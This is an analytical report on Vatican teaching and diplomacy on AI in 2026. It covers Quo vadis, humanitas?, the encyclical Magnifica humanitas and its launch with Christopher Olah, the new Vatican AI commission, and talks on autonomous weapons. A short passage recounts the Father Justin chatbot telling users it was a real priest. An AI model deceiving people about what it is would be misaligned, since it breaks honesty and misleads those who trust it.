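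The commission extends this account to memory, fearing that digital culture weakens the sense of a past that leads somewhere by keeping everything available. "Computers do not remember; they merely store data," it writes. A phone can show a photograph of a funeral on each anniversary, but it does not grieve. As with intelligence in *Antiqua et nova*, the distinction depends partly on the definition of memory, since engineers use the word to mean only storage and retrieval.

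Amor Pan found the chapter on identity the least interesting in the document, though he thought it could have been the most valuable. His criticism has some merit. The commission asks what criteria identify an "authentic human identity" and names accepting one's body, giving oneself to others and staying open to God. This is advice on how to live, and it does not settle the harder cases that technology raises. The first chapter mentions the idea of moving self-awareness into digital media that would outlast the body. One would expect the chapter on identity to ask whether the copy would be the same person. The commission's belief that an immortal soul gives form to each living body implies that it would not, but the commission never argues this.

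### How the document was received

Most of the early coverage came from Catholic outlets, and its headlines varied widely. The most widely used headline, about replacing God with "a world governed by machines", came from Mares's report for OSV News, a Catholic wire service. Catholic papers in Baltimore, Texas and Kentucky used it, and the National Catholic Reporter also carried the story, so a single report accounts for much of the impression that the Vatican had issued a warning about AI.

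The report covers the whole document, and Mares rightly says that the commission aims its sharpest criticism at transhumanism and posthumanism. But the report contains two slips. Mares describes AI as capable of "replacing all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence", which the commission says only of a future AGI. She also quotes the commission as saying that humanity's future "is not decided in bioengineering laboratories", a sentence that does not appear in the English version and may come from a summary. The first reporters had no English text to check.

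Other writers came closer to the document's subject. Esparza (2026), in *Vatican warns against "tech superhuman" myth*, focused on the dream of a superhuman future. InfoVaticana, a Spanish Catholic site, stressed identity and dignity, and Piro put relationships ahead of technology. The headline closest to the commission's own thesis was *Human life is a vocation*, from a news report reposted on a parish website.

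Despite the headlines about AI, most of the document is about other subjects. Artificial intelligence comes up in 11 of the 164 paragraphs, and only once after paragraph 46, in a list. A likely reason, according to the Catholic news outlet Zeale, is that transhumanism seemed the more pressing concern when the work began. The commission's term opened eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The headlines did have some basis, since much of the first chapter is about digital life.

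One Italian newspaper's coverage shows that readers could focus on very different parts of the document. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana began with transsexuality. Two days later it published Scandroglio (2026), *Tecnologia, social, IA*, which is about the risk that human beings become objects. Scandroglio returned to the document on 25 March. *L’intelligenza artificiale, una conoscenza amputata e di parte* describes AI as an "amputated" and partial kind of knowledge.

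Secular coverage seems to have been thin. *Vatican addresses humanity in the age of AI and transhumanism*, from the Slovak news outlet Statement, set the document against the billions that technology companies are spending on AI, genetic modification and brain implants. World Religion News' *Vatican Deepens Its AI Warning*, an article about not handing human judgement to machines, still has a chatbot's citation markers between its paragraphs, so a chatbot probably wrote at least some of it.

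Theologians were mostly approving. Bodrožić (2026), in *Čovječanstvo, kamo ideš?*, an editorial in a Croatian theological journal, praised the commission for showing that theology can address current problems, but did not mention AI. Amor Pan admired the document's foundations and thought it very brave to criticise a globalised economy in which strong powers protect their interests at the expense of weaker cultures, but he found the conclusion redundant. Patheos' *The Heresies of Today's Technology* recommended the study to Protestants, but claimed it identifies transhumanism and posthumanism as heresies. The commission only draws an analogy with Gnosticism, and a form of the word "heresy" appears only in the Latin title of an ancient book in its notes.

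The most hostile response came from traditionalists. LifeSiteNews' *Pope Leo endorses Francis' error of 'infinite dignity' in new Vatican document* (2026) argues that only God's dignity is infinite, and that calling human dignity infinite disregards original sin. The document has a whole section on sin and "wounded freedom", which makes the second charge hard to sustain. The pope's permission to publish the document does not make the phrase his own, but LifeSiteNews has better evidence that he endorses it. In January 2026, Leo thanked the doctrinal office for reaffirming "the infinite dignity of every human being".

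LifeSiteNews also complains that the commission does not build on natural law, the moral order that Catholics believe reason can find in human nature. The complaint is accurate, and it helps explain why the document differs from Rerum novarum (1891). Leo XIII thought he could derive from human nature a minimum wage that bound every employer, Catholic or not. The commission describes tensions, gifts and callings, and it is much harder to derive a rule about pay from these.

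Mares, Zeale, LifeSiteNews, Amor Pan and Bodrožić wrote about the document without mentioning *Rerum novarum* or the industrial revolution. SIR, the Italian bishops' news agency, quoted Leo's sentence from paragraph 4 on the new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour", but left out the words "another industrial revolution".

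## The encyclical Magnifica humanitas, May 2026

Most reporters on the March document left out the industrial revolution, but Leo XIV clearly linked it to AI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). It is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. As an encyclical, it is the pope's own teaching and outranks both the International Theological Commission's study and *Antiqua et nova*.

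### The presentation on 25 May

Leo XIV attended the presentation of the encyclical in the Synod Hall and spoke for about ten minutes. Popes usually leave such presentations to cardinals. According to 9colonne, an Italian news agency, no pope had ever attended the presentation of his own encyclical before.

The Holy See Press Office (2026) issued a list of speakers beforehand, which included Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and Michael Czerny and the theologians Anna Rowlands and Léocadie Lushombo. The only AI researcher on it was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Olah leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) called him a curious choice, as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire from one of the world's most valuable AI companies.

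*Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (National Catholic Register, 2026) reports that some Catholics worried Olah's presence would look like a papal endorsement of Anthropic or of the whole industry. Leo XIV singled Olah out for thanks and accepted, in the name of the Church, an invitation to "walk together". Some listeners misheard this as "work together", and people joked online that the pope would join Anthropic as an "angel investor". Leo had promised conversation and had not approved any product, but a company can still gain prestige from a seat beside the pope.

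The Vatican kept the text unusually secret. Many bishops received only short summaries in advance, and reporters had five and a half hours to read more than 42,000 words and write about them. The encyclical was the first to appear without a Latin version, which traditionally settles disputes about meaning. The Vatican published it in eight modern languages, and an official told reporters that there was "no original". Arguments that depend on a single English word are therefore risky until readers have compared several versions.

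### From a comparison to a teaching

In May 2025 Leo XIV told the cardinals that the Church could offer its existing Social Doctrine in response to "another industrial revolution". In paragraph 4 of the encyclical he treats AI as the *res novae* of the present, the "new things" that the Church's teaching must answer. In paragraph 17 he adds that AI challenges Social Doctrine "from within".

This phrase suggests a challenge from within, meaning that the principles themselves may have to develop before they can be used to answer it. Not every new case requires this. A law against theft, for example, already covers stolen phones. The just wage is a plausible example of a principle that may have to develop, since it does not help people whom no employer needs.

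In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) also made a stronger claim about the scale of the change than he had a year earlier. He recalled the factory workers, uprooted families and new forms of poverty that Leo XIII had seen, then said that people now face a transformation "of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences". He credited Leo XIII mainly with understanding that the Church "could not remain distant" from such changes. This gives popes a reason to speak about AI but doesn't settle how many of the remedies of 1891 still apply.

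Leo XIV said the encyclical was born from listening, as *Rerum novarum* had been, and named scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers among the people he had heard. He also mentioned "the silence of those who have no voice" when others make decisions. He did not mention trade unions, although he had regretted their weakness the previous October. Leo XIII had put much of his hope in workers' associations.

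Leo XIV wrote for readers well beyond the Church. His more than 200 references include the United Nations Charter, Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* and Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning*, as well as Augustine and Aquinas. He also cites Romano Guardini, from whom the International Theological Commission took its idea of polar tensions. He signed the encyclical only ten weeks after the commission published its long case against transhumanism and posthumanism, which he also discusses.

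### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV holds that technology is never neutral, a firmer position than in June 2025, when he called AI "above all else a tool". He presents a choice between proud and distant power, represented by the tower of Babel, and a community that people build together, represented by the rebuilding of Jerusalem. In Genesis, a people with one language build the tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the book of Nehemiah, an official returns to Jerusalem from the Persian court and persuades its discouraged inhabitants to repair the ruined walls.

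The contrast concerns who builds, and for whom. For example, a hospital group might buy a program that schedules nurses' shifts. If the head office installs it overnight and nobody on the wards can question a rota, the group has built the way Babel was built. If the nurses help set the rules and can overturn a bad decision, the group has come closer to Nehemiah's way of building, even if the software is the same.

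In the magazine *First Things*, Ned Desmond called the encyclical a "missed opportunity" and its use of Nehemiah a "blind spot". One difficulty is that walls keep people out, and the biblical Nehemiah opposed marriages between the people of Jerusalem and their neighbours. Leo XIV anticipated part of this objection and said at the presentation that the image "does not legitimize closures or divisions". Another chapter of the Book of Nehemiah would suit his purpose well. In it, poor families complain that they have mortgaged their fields and sold their children into bondage, and Nehemiah makes the rich return the land and stop charging interest.

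### Power in private hands

In paragraphs 5 and 95, Leo XIV expresses concern about technological power in private hands. He had warned in January 2026 that a handful of companies held "oligopolistic control" of AI. In 1931, Pius XI had written about a few people who dominated the economy by controlling credit.

Olah conceded much of this. In an opinion article, Wagman (2026) quotes his admission that AI companies face "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Wagman also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" and said that people like himself should not decide the technology's future. Wagman thinks governments should ask why Silicon Valley and the Vatican agree on this.

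Competition explains part of the problem. Two companies might each want to test a new model for six more months, but if either waits alone, it may lose customers and investors to the other, so both release early. Even well-intentioned companies face this pressure, and a rule that binds both removes it. This is a stronger case for regulation than distrust of particular executives, and it shows why a voluntary agreement such as the Rome Call could achieve little.

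A sceptic could answer that large companies sometimes welcome regulation because small rivals cannot afford to comply. An executive's support is therefore weak evidence that a particular law is good. Legislators could reduce the disadvantage to small companies by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers.

Olah also called for "informed critics" and for a long collaboration between the people who build AI and "those who can see what we, from inside, cannot". These critics would need access to what companies know about their systems, and a company that chooses its own critics can also decide how much to show them.

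### Are AI systems built or cultivated?

In paragraph 98, Leo XIV writes that people "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them. The description suits large language models. Developers choose a general structure, a body of text and a goal for training. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and no programmer writes the rules it ends up following.

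This is more accurate than the March document, where the International Theological Commission describes programmers as setting the criteria for automated decisions. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, since a developer can truthfully say that nobody chose the rule that harmed someone. One answer is that the developer can still be to blame, just as a gardener is to blame for planting something poisonous beside a playground, even without having designed the poison.

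The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* quotes Olah as saying that AI systems are "grown" on a structure roughly modelled on the brain, and that they remain mysterious in important ways to their makers, "as the Holy Father observes".

### What machines understand

The two men disagreed about the next paragraph, in which Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no knowledge "from within" of things such as friendship, love, responsibility and work. He adds that they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences, and that "they do not understand what they produce". His reason is that they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which human beings grow in wisdom.

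Olah said from the platform, with Leo XIV present, that AI systems "are not the cold, calculating robots we were promised" and compared them to fictional characters come to life. According to National Catholic Register, he reported that researchers find evidence of introspection in these systems, along with structures that mirror results from human neuroscience and states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *RTMH* that Olah had endorsed the encyclical while disagreeing with its central point.

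The word "functionally" makes the disagreement narrower than it sounds. A state functions like fear if it arises in response to threats and makes a system more cautious. Researchers can establish this without knowing whether the system feels anything. Olah's findings could therefore all be correct even if no machine knows from within what friendship means.

They are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI systems do not understand what they produce. If a model can accurately report some of its own internal states, and explain and correct its own work, many people would say it understands something. Leo XIV can reply that real understanding requires a life with other people and with God, but that is a claim about what the word "understand" should mean, and a test of a model's abilities could not disprove it. *Antiqua et nova* has the same difficulty with the word "intelligence".

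His two paragraphs are also in tension. If even the makers of these systems find them mysterious, anyone would find it hard to be certain about what the systems lack. Leo XIV's confidence cannot come from inspecting the machines, so it must rest on his Christian anthropology, in which understanding belongs to a person with a body and a soul. A reader who does not share that belief has less reason to be sure either way. Olah's company sells such models and may benefit if people find them fascinating, so confirmation by researchers outside the industry would be valuable.

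People can accept the practical part of paragraph 99 whether or not they think AI systems may have feelings. A bank that refuses a loan cannot excuse itself by saying that its program made the decision, since nobody can fine a program or make it apologise.

### Work and its purpose

Leo XIV warns that AI could make civilisation "less human" and reduce the value of human work, which he regards as essential to finding purpose and fulfilment. This continues John Paul II's argument that work matters chiefly because of the person who does it. It also goes beyond *Rerum novarum*, in which Leo XIII derived the right to a wage from the duty to stay alive.

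The difference matters when a machine reduces the amount of work. Suppose a firm employs 100 people five days a week, and new software cuts the work needed from 500 person-days to 300. The firm can dismiss 40 people and keep 60 at full time, or it can keep all 100 for three days each. If wages are the only concern, the first plan is acceptable as long as somebody supports the 40. If work also gives people purpose, that is a strong reason to prefer the second. But three days' pay may be too little to live on, so the firm would have to pass on part of its savings from the software. A concern for purpose therefore leads back to Leo XIII's minimum wage and to the question of who owns the machines.

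One objection is that many people find their purpose in family, friendship or prayer, and do their jobs only for the money. A man who cleans chicken sheds at night may be glad to stop. Leo XIV could answer that unpaid care and voluntary service are work too, but that answer weakens the case for preserving paid jobs.

At the presentation, Leo XIV also expressed concern about algorithms that can block access to health care, employment and security because their data are "tainted by prejudice and injustice".

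### The apology for slavery

The encyclical includes an apology for the Catholic Church's part in slavery. Leo XIV recalls that Leo XIII formally and absolutely condemned slavery in the 1888 letter *In plurimis*. Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery that same year. In the notes, Leo XIV admits that political and even economic needs "overcame the demands of the Gospel", and that the Church had played down how incompatible slavery was with a Christian conscience.

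The admission bears on his comparison with 1891. Popes have tended to describe *Rerum novarum* as proof that the Church responds when economic change threatens human dignity. But the Church responded to slavery centuries late, and had taken part in it. A critic could ask why anyone should trust its judgement about AI. Leo XIV's candour is a partial answer, because an institution that explains how profit and politics once distorted its own judgement gives a good reason to examine how they distort other people's now.

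### Disarming AI

The most widely repeated phrase from the launch was Leo XIV's statement that AI "needs to be disarmed", which the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development used as a headline (*Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, 2026). He said he had chosen the strong word to attract attention. He compared AI with nuclear energy and said that every great technical power needs moral discernment and "public control".

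When Leo says AI should be "disarmed", he means that people should free it from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". This covers much more than weapons. It would also apply, for example, to a welfare office that uses a program to exclude people.

The nuclear comparison works better as a statement of purpose than as a plan. Governments can agree to limit warheads partly because inspectors can count them and because the material is scarce and hard to make. Anyone can copy AI software, and the same model may help one user plan an attack and another schedule ambulances. The advanced chips and large data centres used to train the most capable models are easier to find, so a treaty could start with those, though it would do little about models that people had already copied.

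Leo XIV argues that weapons under less human control make it easier for governments to start wars, and he warns against an arms race in AI. *Antiqua et nova* contained a similar argument. If a government expects to lose 5,000 drones instead of 5,000 soldiers, it has no deaths to justify to soldiers' families, only the cost of the drones. Even if accurate machines killed fewer civilians in each attack, as a defender of autonomous weapons might argue, the total number of deaths could still rise if governments attacked more often.

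Leo XIV also calls just war theory "outdated" and says people have too often used it "to justify any kind of war". The theory sets out conditions, such as a just cause and the exhaustion of peaceful means, that Catholic thinkers since Augustine have used to judge whether a war is permissible. Francis had already written in 2020 that its criteria had become very difficult to apply.

His complaint about misuse is historically fair, since rulers on both sides of many wars have claimed a just cause. But misuse alone does not make a standard wrong, and people often need that standard to show that a ruler's excuse is false. His argument is stronger if it is about the weapons, because commanders cannot easily promise a proportionate attack when they cannot predict what their own systems will do.

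### Praise and criticism

Much of the early reaction was favourable. Rowlands called the encyclical "a gift to the world" (Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, *Magnifica humanitas is “a gift to the world,” says Professor Anna Rowlands*), though she had helped to present it and so was hardly a detached judge. In the National Catholic Reporter, Sally Scholz admired its emphasis on solidarity and said it "beautifully synthesizes the tradition".

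Critics disagreed about whether Leo XIV had gone too far or not far enough. Matthew Walther, a Catholic writer who opposes AI, complained in the New York Times that the text was "disappointingly measured and cautious". Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, an article in the Jesuit magazine America, also found the pope's judgements "measured". This caution is reasonable on technical questions, because Leo XIV told his audience that the Church does not "possess technical answers", and the technology could soon change after a pope had ruled on its details. It is harder to defend on moral questions, such as what an employer owes to the people it replaces, because those require no knowledge of software.

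Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, had the opposite concern. He thought the encyclical could do good as part of a balanced wider picture, but that Europe had shown the danger of lacking that balance. He seems to mean that a society can pay so much attention to the risks of technology that it loses the benefits. Leo XIV and his colleagues tried to prevent people from reading the encyclical in such a one-sided way. In *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, Czerny (2026) described AI as one of the great accomplishments of human ingenuity, of which humanity can be proud. Leo XIV praised engineers whose work could relieve "immense suffering" and said, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence". Still, people remember the word "disarmed", which he chose so that they would.

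Luma Simms, in the journal Providence, objected that Leo XIV never mentions *Humanae vitae*, the 1968 encyclical in which Paul VI rejected artificial contraception, and feared that Catholic social thought might leave it behind. The omission is noticeable because Leo's encyclical discusses using technology to remake human beings, and Paul VI had also asked how far people may control their own bodies. But a pope does not withdraw an earlier teaching by failing to cite it, and a long passage on contraception would probably have dominated coverage of an encyclical on AI.

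Other readers looked for criticism of people the encyclical doesn't name. In paragraph 213, Leo XIV quotes J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*: "It is not our part to master all the tides of the world". John Grosso, on the Catholic website Where Peter Is, took this as criticism of Peter Thiel, a Tolkien enthusiast who named his company Palantir after the novel's seeing-stones. Grosso may be right, but the quotation also makes sense without any reference to Thiel. In the novel, the wizard Gandalf says this while urging his allies to march against a far stronger enemy. He hopes to distract that enemy from a friend on his way to destroy a weapon too dangerous for anyone to use.

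People also disputed whether AI had written parts of the encyclical. Pangram, an AI-detection program, flagged several paragraphs. The accusation was awkward for a pope who had told priests not to let AI write their homilies. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic doubted that the program was reliable and pointed to a report that Leo XIV had written the text with pen and paper. Neither the Pangram result nor the report is conclusive. Detection programs can mistake formal human prose for AI text, and many people usually contribute to an encyclical, so how the pope wrote does not show how the others did.

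## Vatican institutions, practice and diplomacy on AI since May 2026

The suspicion that AI had written parts of *Magnifica humanitas* raised the question of how Vatican offices themselves use AI. Leo XIV had already approved the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose tasks included addressing that question. The commission brings together several dicasteries, the departments of the Vatican's central administration.

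### The AI commission

Cardinal Michael Czerny founded the commission as head of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, and Leo approved it in an audience on 3 May 2026. *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), the written record of that decision, lists seven member institutions: the dicasteries for integral human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and the pontifical academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. Each sends one representative, and any change to the list needs the pope's approval. The International Theological Commission has no seat of its own, but it advises the doctrine dicastery, which has one.

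Three other bodies send observers to the commission, according to *Pope Leo XIV*, a web page from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. They are the Secretariat of State, which deals with foreign governments; the Secretariat for the Economy, which supervises Vatican finances; and the Governorate, which runs the city-state.

The commission's job is to coordinate. Czerny set it up under an article of the Vatican's constitution that lets department heads form such groups for matters that need "mutual and frequent consultation", according to Angelus News. The coordinating department helps the others exchange information about their AI projects and policies on using AI within the Holy See. The founding text mentions no power to issue binding rules, inspect an office or penalise anyone, so the pope or a department head would probably have to make any guidelines binding. A member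 coordinates for a year, which can be renewed, and the pope then gives the role to another member. This prevents one department from taking over the subject, but the coordinator could change while the guidelines are being drafted.

Journalists often call Czerny the commission's president, but the founding text gives the coordinating role to his department, not to a person. On 30 June, Leo made Sister Alessandra Smerilli the first woman to head that department (O'Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo appoints Italian sister to top Vatican post*). She asked Czerny, now prefect emeritus, to continue coordinating the commission.

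The members first met on 17 June. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) reports that they compared their projects and suggested mapping what already existed, building a website and writing guidelines for the Holy See. Almost six months later, the guidelines and the website were still plans. "We are just getting started," Czerny said in an interview published on 6 December, which InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) summarises. The group meets about once a month, and Czerny now hopes its guidelines will also help dioceses. Six months is not long by Vatican standards, since *Quo vadis, humanitas?* took three years. But a text that took that long would have to avoid describing particular products, because most would be out of date before it appeared.

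### What Vatican diplomats asked of governments

The Vatican's diplomats have been more active in public than the commission. In June one of them called for a "rigorous assessment" of AI while an international scientific panel was preparing to report, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*. In July Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, signed another papal message to the AI for Good summit, which Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) describes as an appeal for dialogue with everyone. On 21 August Leo addressed the annual meeting of a network of Catholic legislators and called its theme, AI, "one of the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*).

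Parolin made the most pointed appeal on 16 September, at a conference in the Italian parliament, shortly after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for slower AI development. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* reports that Parolin hoped "ethical reasoning" lay behind such calls. He asked those involved to stop and reflect on the consequences, and wanted common rules that could "genuinely govern this phenomenon". He worried about countries that "want to go it alone", but did not name them.

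Czerny was more generous to the industry, telling a German newspaper in October that he could hardly think of another case in which the people most deeply involved were among the first to raise the alarm, except perhaps some nuclear physicists. He also considers stricter rules indispensable, according to Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. In Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer at the United Nations there, urged the international community to act. In a talk quoted in Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat*, he said that technology will shape the future but "should not decide what kind of future it is".

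Most of these requests are too general for a government to refuse. The exception is the ban on autonomous weapons, which Francis had demanded. Leo raised it again on 30 October, when he encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps" towards it. They were reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Holy See submitted a position paper.

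The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a ban. Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and finally refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal status open. The treaty has 128 member states, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and any one of them can block a decision because decisions require consensus.

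Parolin's appeal for rules made through "everyone's involvement" therefore gives a veto to the countries he worries about. The 1997 landmine ban is one model for avoiding that veto. Governments frustrated with the same convention negotiated the ban outside that convention and adopted it without the United States, Russia or China. It covers most countries but not the largest armies. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would have the same gap, which might matter more because the states outside it would include those best able to build such weapons.

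### Leo's five considerations for AI scientists

Leo made his appeal about Geneva to a meeting of AI researchers organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Attendees included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the institute's chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. The pope offered five considerations, most of them drawn from his encyclical (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*).

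He began by saying that the future of AI is not already settled. People make the technology, he said, so they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, where necessary, rejecting some of its uses. He said that those who see only a race look at the finish line and forget whoever is left behind. He also preferred a reliable system that serves people to a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Developers can use this as a test when deciding whether to release a model, but it is hard to meet while even they do not fully understand their systems.

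He next argued that machines are "tools, not persons" and should not be given rights or legal personhood. His first reason was the encyclical's claim that AI systems have no body or experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. His second, which does not depend on Leo's view of the soul, was that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". For example, if a delivery company could register its routing program as a legal person, a pedestrian injured because of the program's instructions might have to sue the program, which owns nothing, while the company kept its money.

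The main counterargument is that nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system can suffer. If some future system can, refusing it any protection would allow cruelty on a vast scale, since programs are easy to copy. Protecting AI systems also need not relieve anyone else of liability. The law forbids cruelty to dogs but still holds owners liable when their dogs bite. Leo's legal argument is therefore strong against a form of personhood that shifts liability away from companies, but weak against a rule that only forbids mistreating AI systems. His only argument against that rule is the encyclical's claim that machines feel nothing.

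Leo then turned to decisions that people must never delegate. He feared that someone entered in a border control database becomes "a mere data point". The English version, reproduced in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), pairs this example with a person on a "target list". The Italian instead has a list of suspects, which sounds more like police work than war. In both versions, decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

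Requiring oversight is less strict than banning delegation, and much depends on what counts as "effective". A border guard who has to clear 400 computer alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. He formally oversees every decision, but the program makes most of them. To meet Leo's standard, the border agency would have to hire more guards or act on fewer alerts.

In his fourth consideration, Leo applied the principle of the common good and asked that the benefits of AI reach everyone, especially those most in need, but he did not say who should pay for this.

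Leo ended by saying that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, above all international ones, that can put them into practice. He called this challenge "perhaps the most urgent". (The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) dropped the "perhaps".) He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

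This is the most important of the five, because it moves the Vatican beyond the voluntary promises of the Rome Call. It also makes the task sound more administrative than it is, because an international regulator would have to resolve the conflicts between principles that the Rome Call left open, and governments would disagree about them. The institution's designers would decide who settles these conflicts, but Leo left the design open, along with how much power national and local authorities would keep.

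### Czerny's November speeches

Czerny explained the encyclical to different audiences in November. At a European AI forum on 19 November, he returned to Babel and Jerusalem and pointed out that both were collective efforts. According to Vatican News' *Cardenal Michael Czerny* (2026), he asked his listeners to consider what they want to build, not only what they already have.

Four days later he spoke at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome under the title "Breaking the Chains of New Forms of Slavery in the Age of AI". The word "slavery" is especially significant after Leo's apology in the encyclical, and Leo XIII had also compared the condition of the poor to slavery in 1891. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* emphasises his remedy, an education that teaches the young to love truth, admit the limits of what they know and want peace. This could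 help a student who lets a chatbot do her thinking, but it would do much less for a worker whose employer uses software to control every minute of the day, because that worker needs a union, a labour inspector or another job.

### The Church's own use of AI

Catholics have been building chatbots since at least 2023, when a technology company launched Magisterium AI, which answers questions from a library of Church documents and cites them. In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends the faith, introduced a chatbot in the form of a priest called Father Justin. It told users it was a real priest, and the group removed its clerical title within days of the launch.

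A chatbot that cites its sources avoids that mistake but can still subtly mislead users about how authoritative a text is. If someone asks what the Church teaches about human enhancement, it may quote *Quo vadis, humanitas?* beside an encyclical, and a user who does not know the difference in rank will take both for papal teaching. Developers could reduce this risk by labelling each quotation with its document type.

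The best-known guidance for clergy is Leo's advice to the priests of Rome not to let AI write their homilies. For teachers and researchers, *Antiqua et nova* asks anyone who uses AI in their work to disclose it. Neither is a detailed code, and Vatican City's own AI rules do not apply to parishes elsewhere. Czerny wants guidelines that will help administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well. His commission also plans to ask dioceses what they already do, which suggests that the Vatican does not yet fully know.

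Such guidelines would have to deal with awkward everyday cases. A parish secretary may paste a letter about a family's debts into a commercial chatbot to draft a reply, sharing what the family told the parish in confidence. A Catholic school may want to punish pupils whose essays a detection program flags. The dispute over the encyclical, which a similar program flagged, is a good reason to forbid punishment on that evidence alone.

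Catholic universities have closer ties to the industry. Taylor Black, who directs the AI institute at the Catholic University of America, is also an AI executive at Microsoft, according to Fortune. His inside knowledge of the products is valuable to students, but he may find it harder to criticise Microsoft.

### Influence, meetings and praise

The Vatican can easily get companies and scientists to come to Rome. Fortune describes the invitation to Anthropic for the encyclical's launch as part of a decade-long effort to talk to Silicon Valley. Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life also held an event on changing occupations with the consulting firm Deloitte, whose regional chief executive spoke beside the academy's president. These meetings are evidence of access, but not of changes to laws, treaties or company policies.

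Praise is even weaker evidence, especially from people who already agreed with Leo. A developer changing course after hearing him would be stronger evidence. Tegmark hailed the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*, but his institute had helped to organise the October meeting. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders", but at the meeting he had endorsed Russell's view that the industry's current path is untenable. Leo observed that his guests seemed to share an unease about how AI was developing.

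The clearest documented effect of Leo's concern is inside the Vatican, where it led to a new commission. Outside the Vatican, the best test so far is the Geneva conference, because Leo asked identifiable governments to take a particular step by a particular date, and they did not take it. That outcome is weak evidence of how persuasive he was, because the conference required consensus and he could have convinced 127 states and still failed.

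Influence on national laws is harder to trace. One of the legislators who heard Leo in August might add a right of appeal against automated decisions to a bill without mentioning the pope, while another might quote *Magnifica humanitas* in support of a bill she had drafted a year earlier. To credit the Vatican with a law, a historian would need evidence of what changed after it intervened, such as successive drafts or a minister's account of why the government changed its mind. Similarly, if a company delayed a model and cited the encyclical, the historian would need to know whether its engineers had already found a fault.

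## How well the comparison with the industrial revolution holds

Leo XIV's appeals to governments rest partly on history, since he reasons that AI is now doing to people what factories did to them in Leo XIII's time. The comparison contains at least four claims that evidence can test:

- Machines displace workers or make their jobs worse.
- Owners receive the gains long before workers do.
- Power gathers in a few hands.
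- Governments, churches and unions respond late.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) tested that description against estimates of British output and pay. He found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

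Allen explains both periods by the demand for capital. New machines made investment more profitable, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%, while labour's fell from about 60% to about 50%. Owners saved part of these profits and invested them. Once there was as much capital as the new technology required, wages began to rise with output. Other historians attribute the pause to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain, all of which made food expensive. Allen thinks these may have been incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them.

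Wage gains took decades to reach workers, which limits the reassurance people sometimes draw from this history. A girl who entered a spinning mill at ten in 1780 would have been seventy before the pause in wage growth ended.

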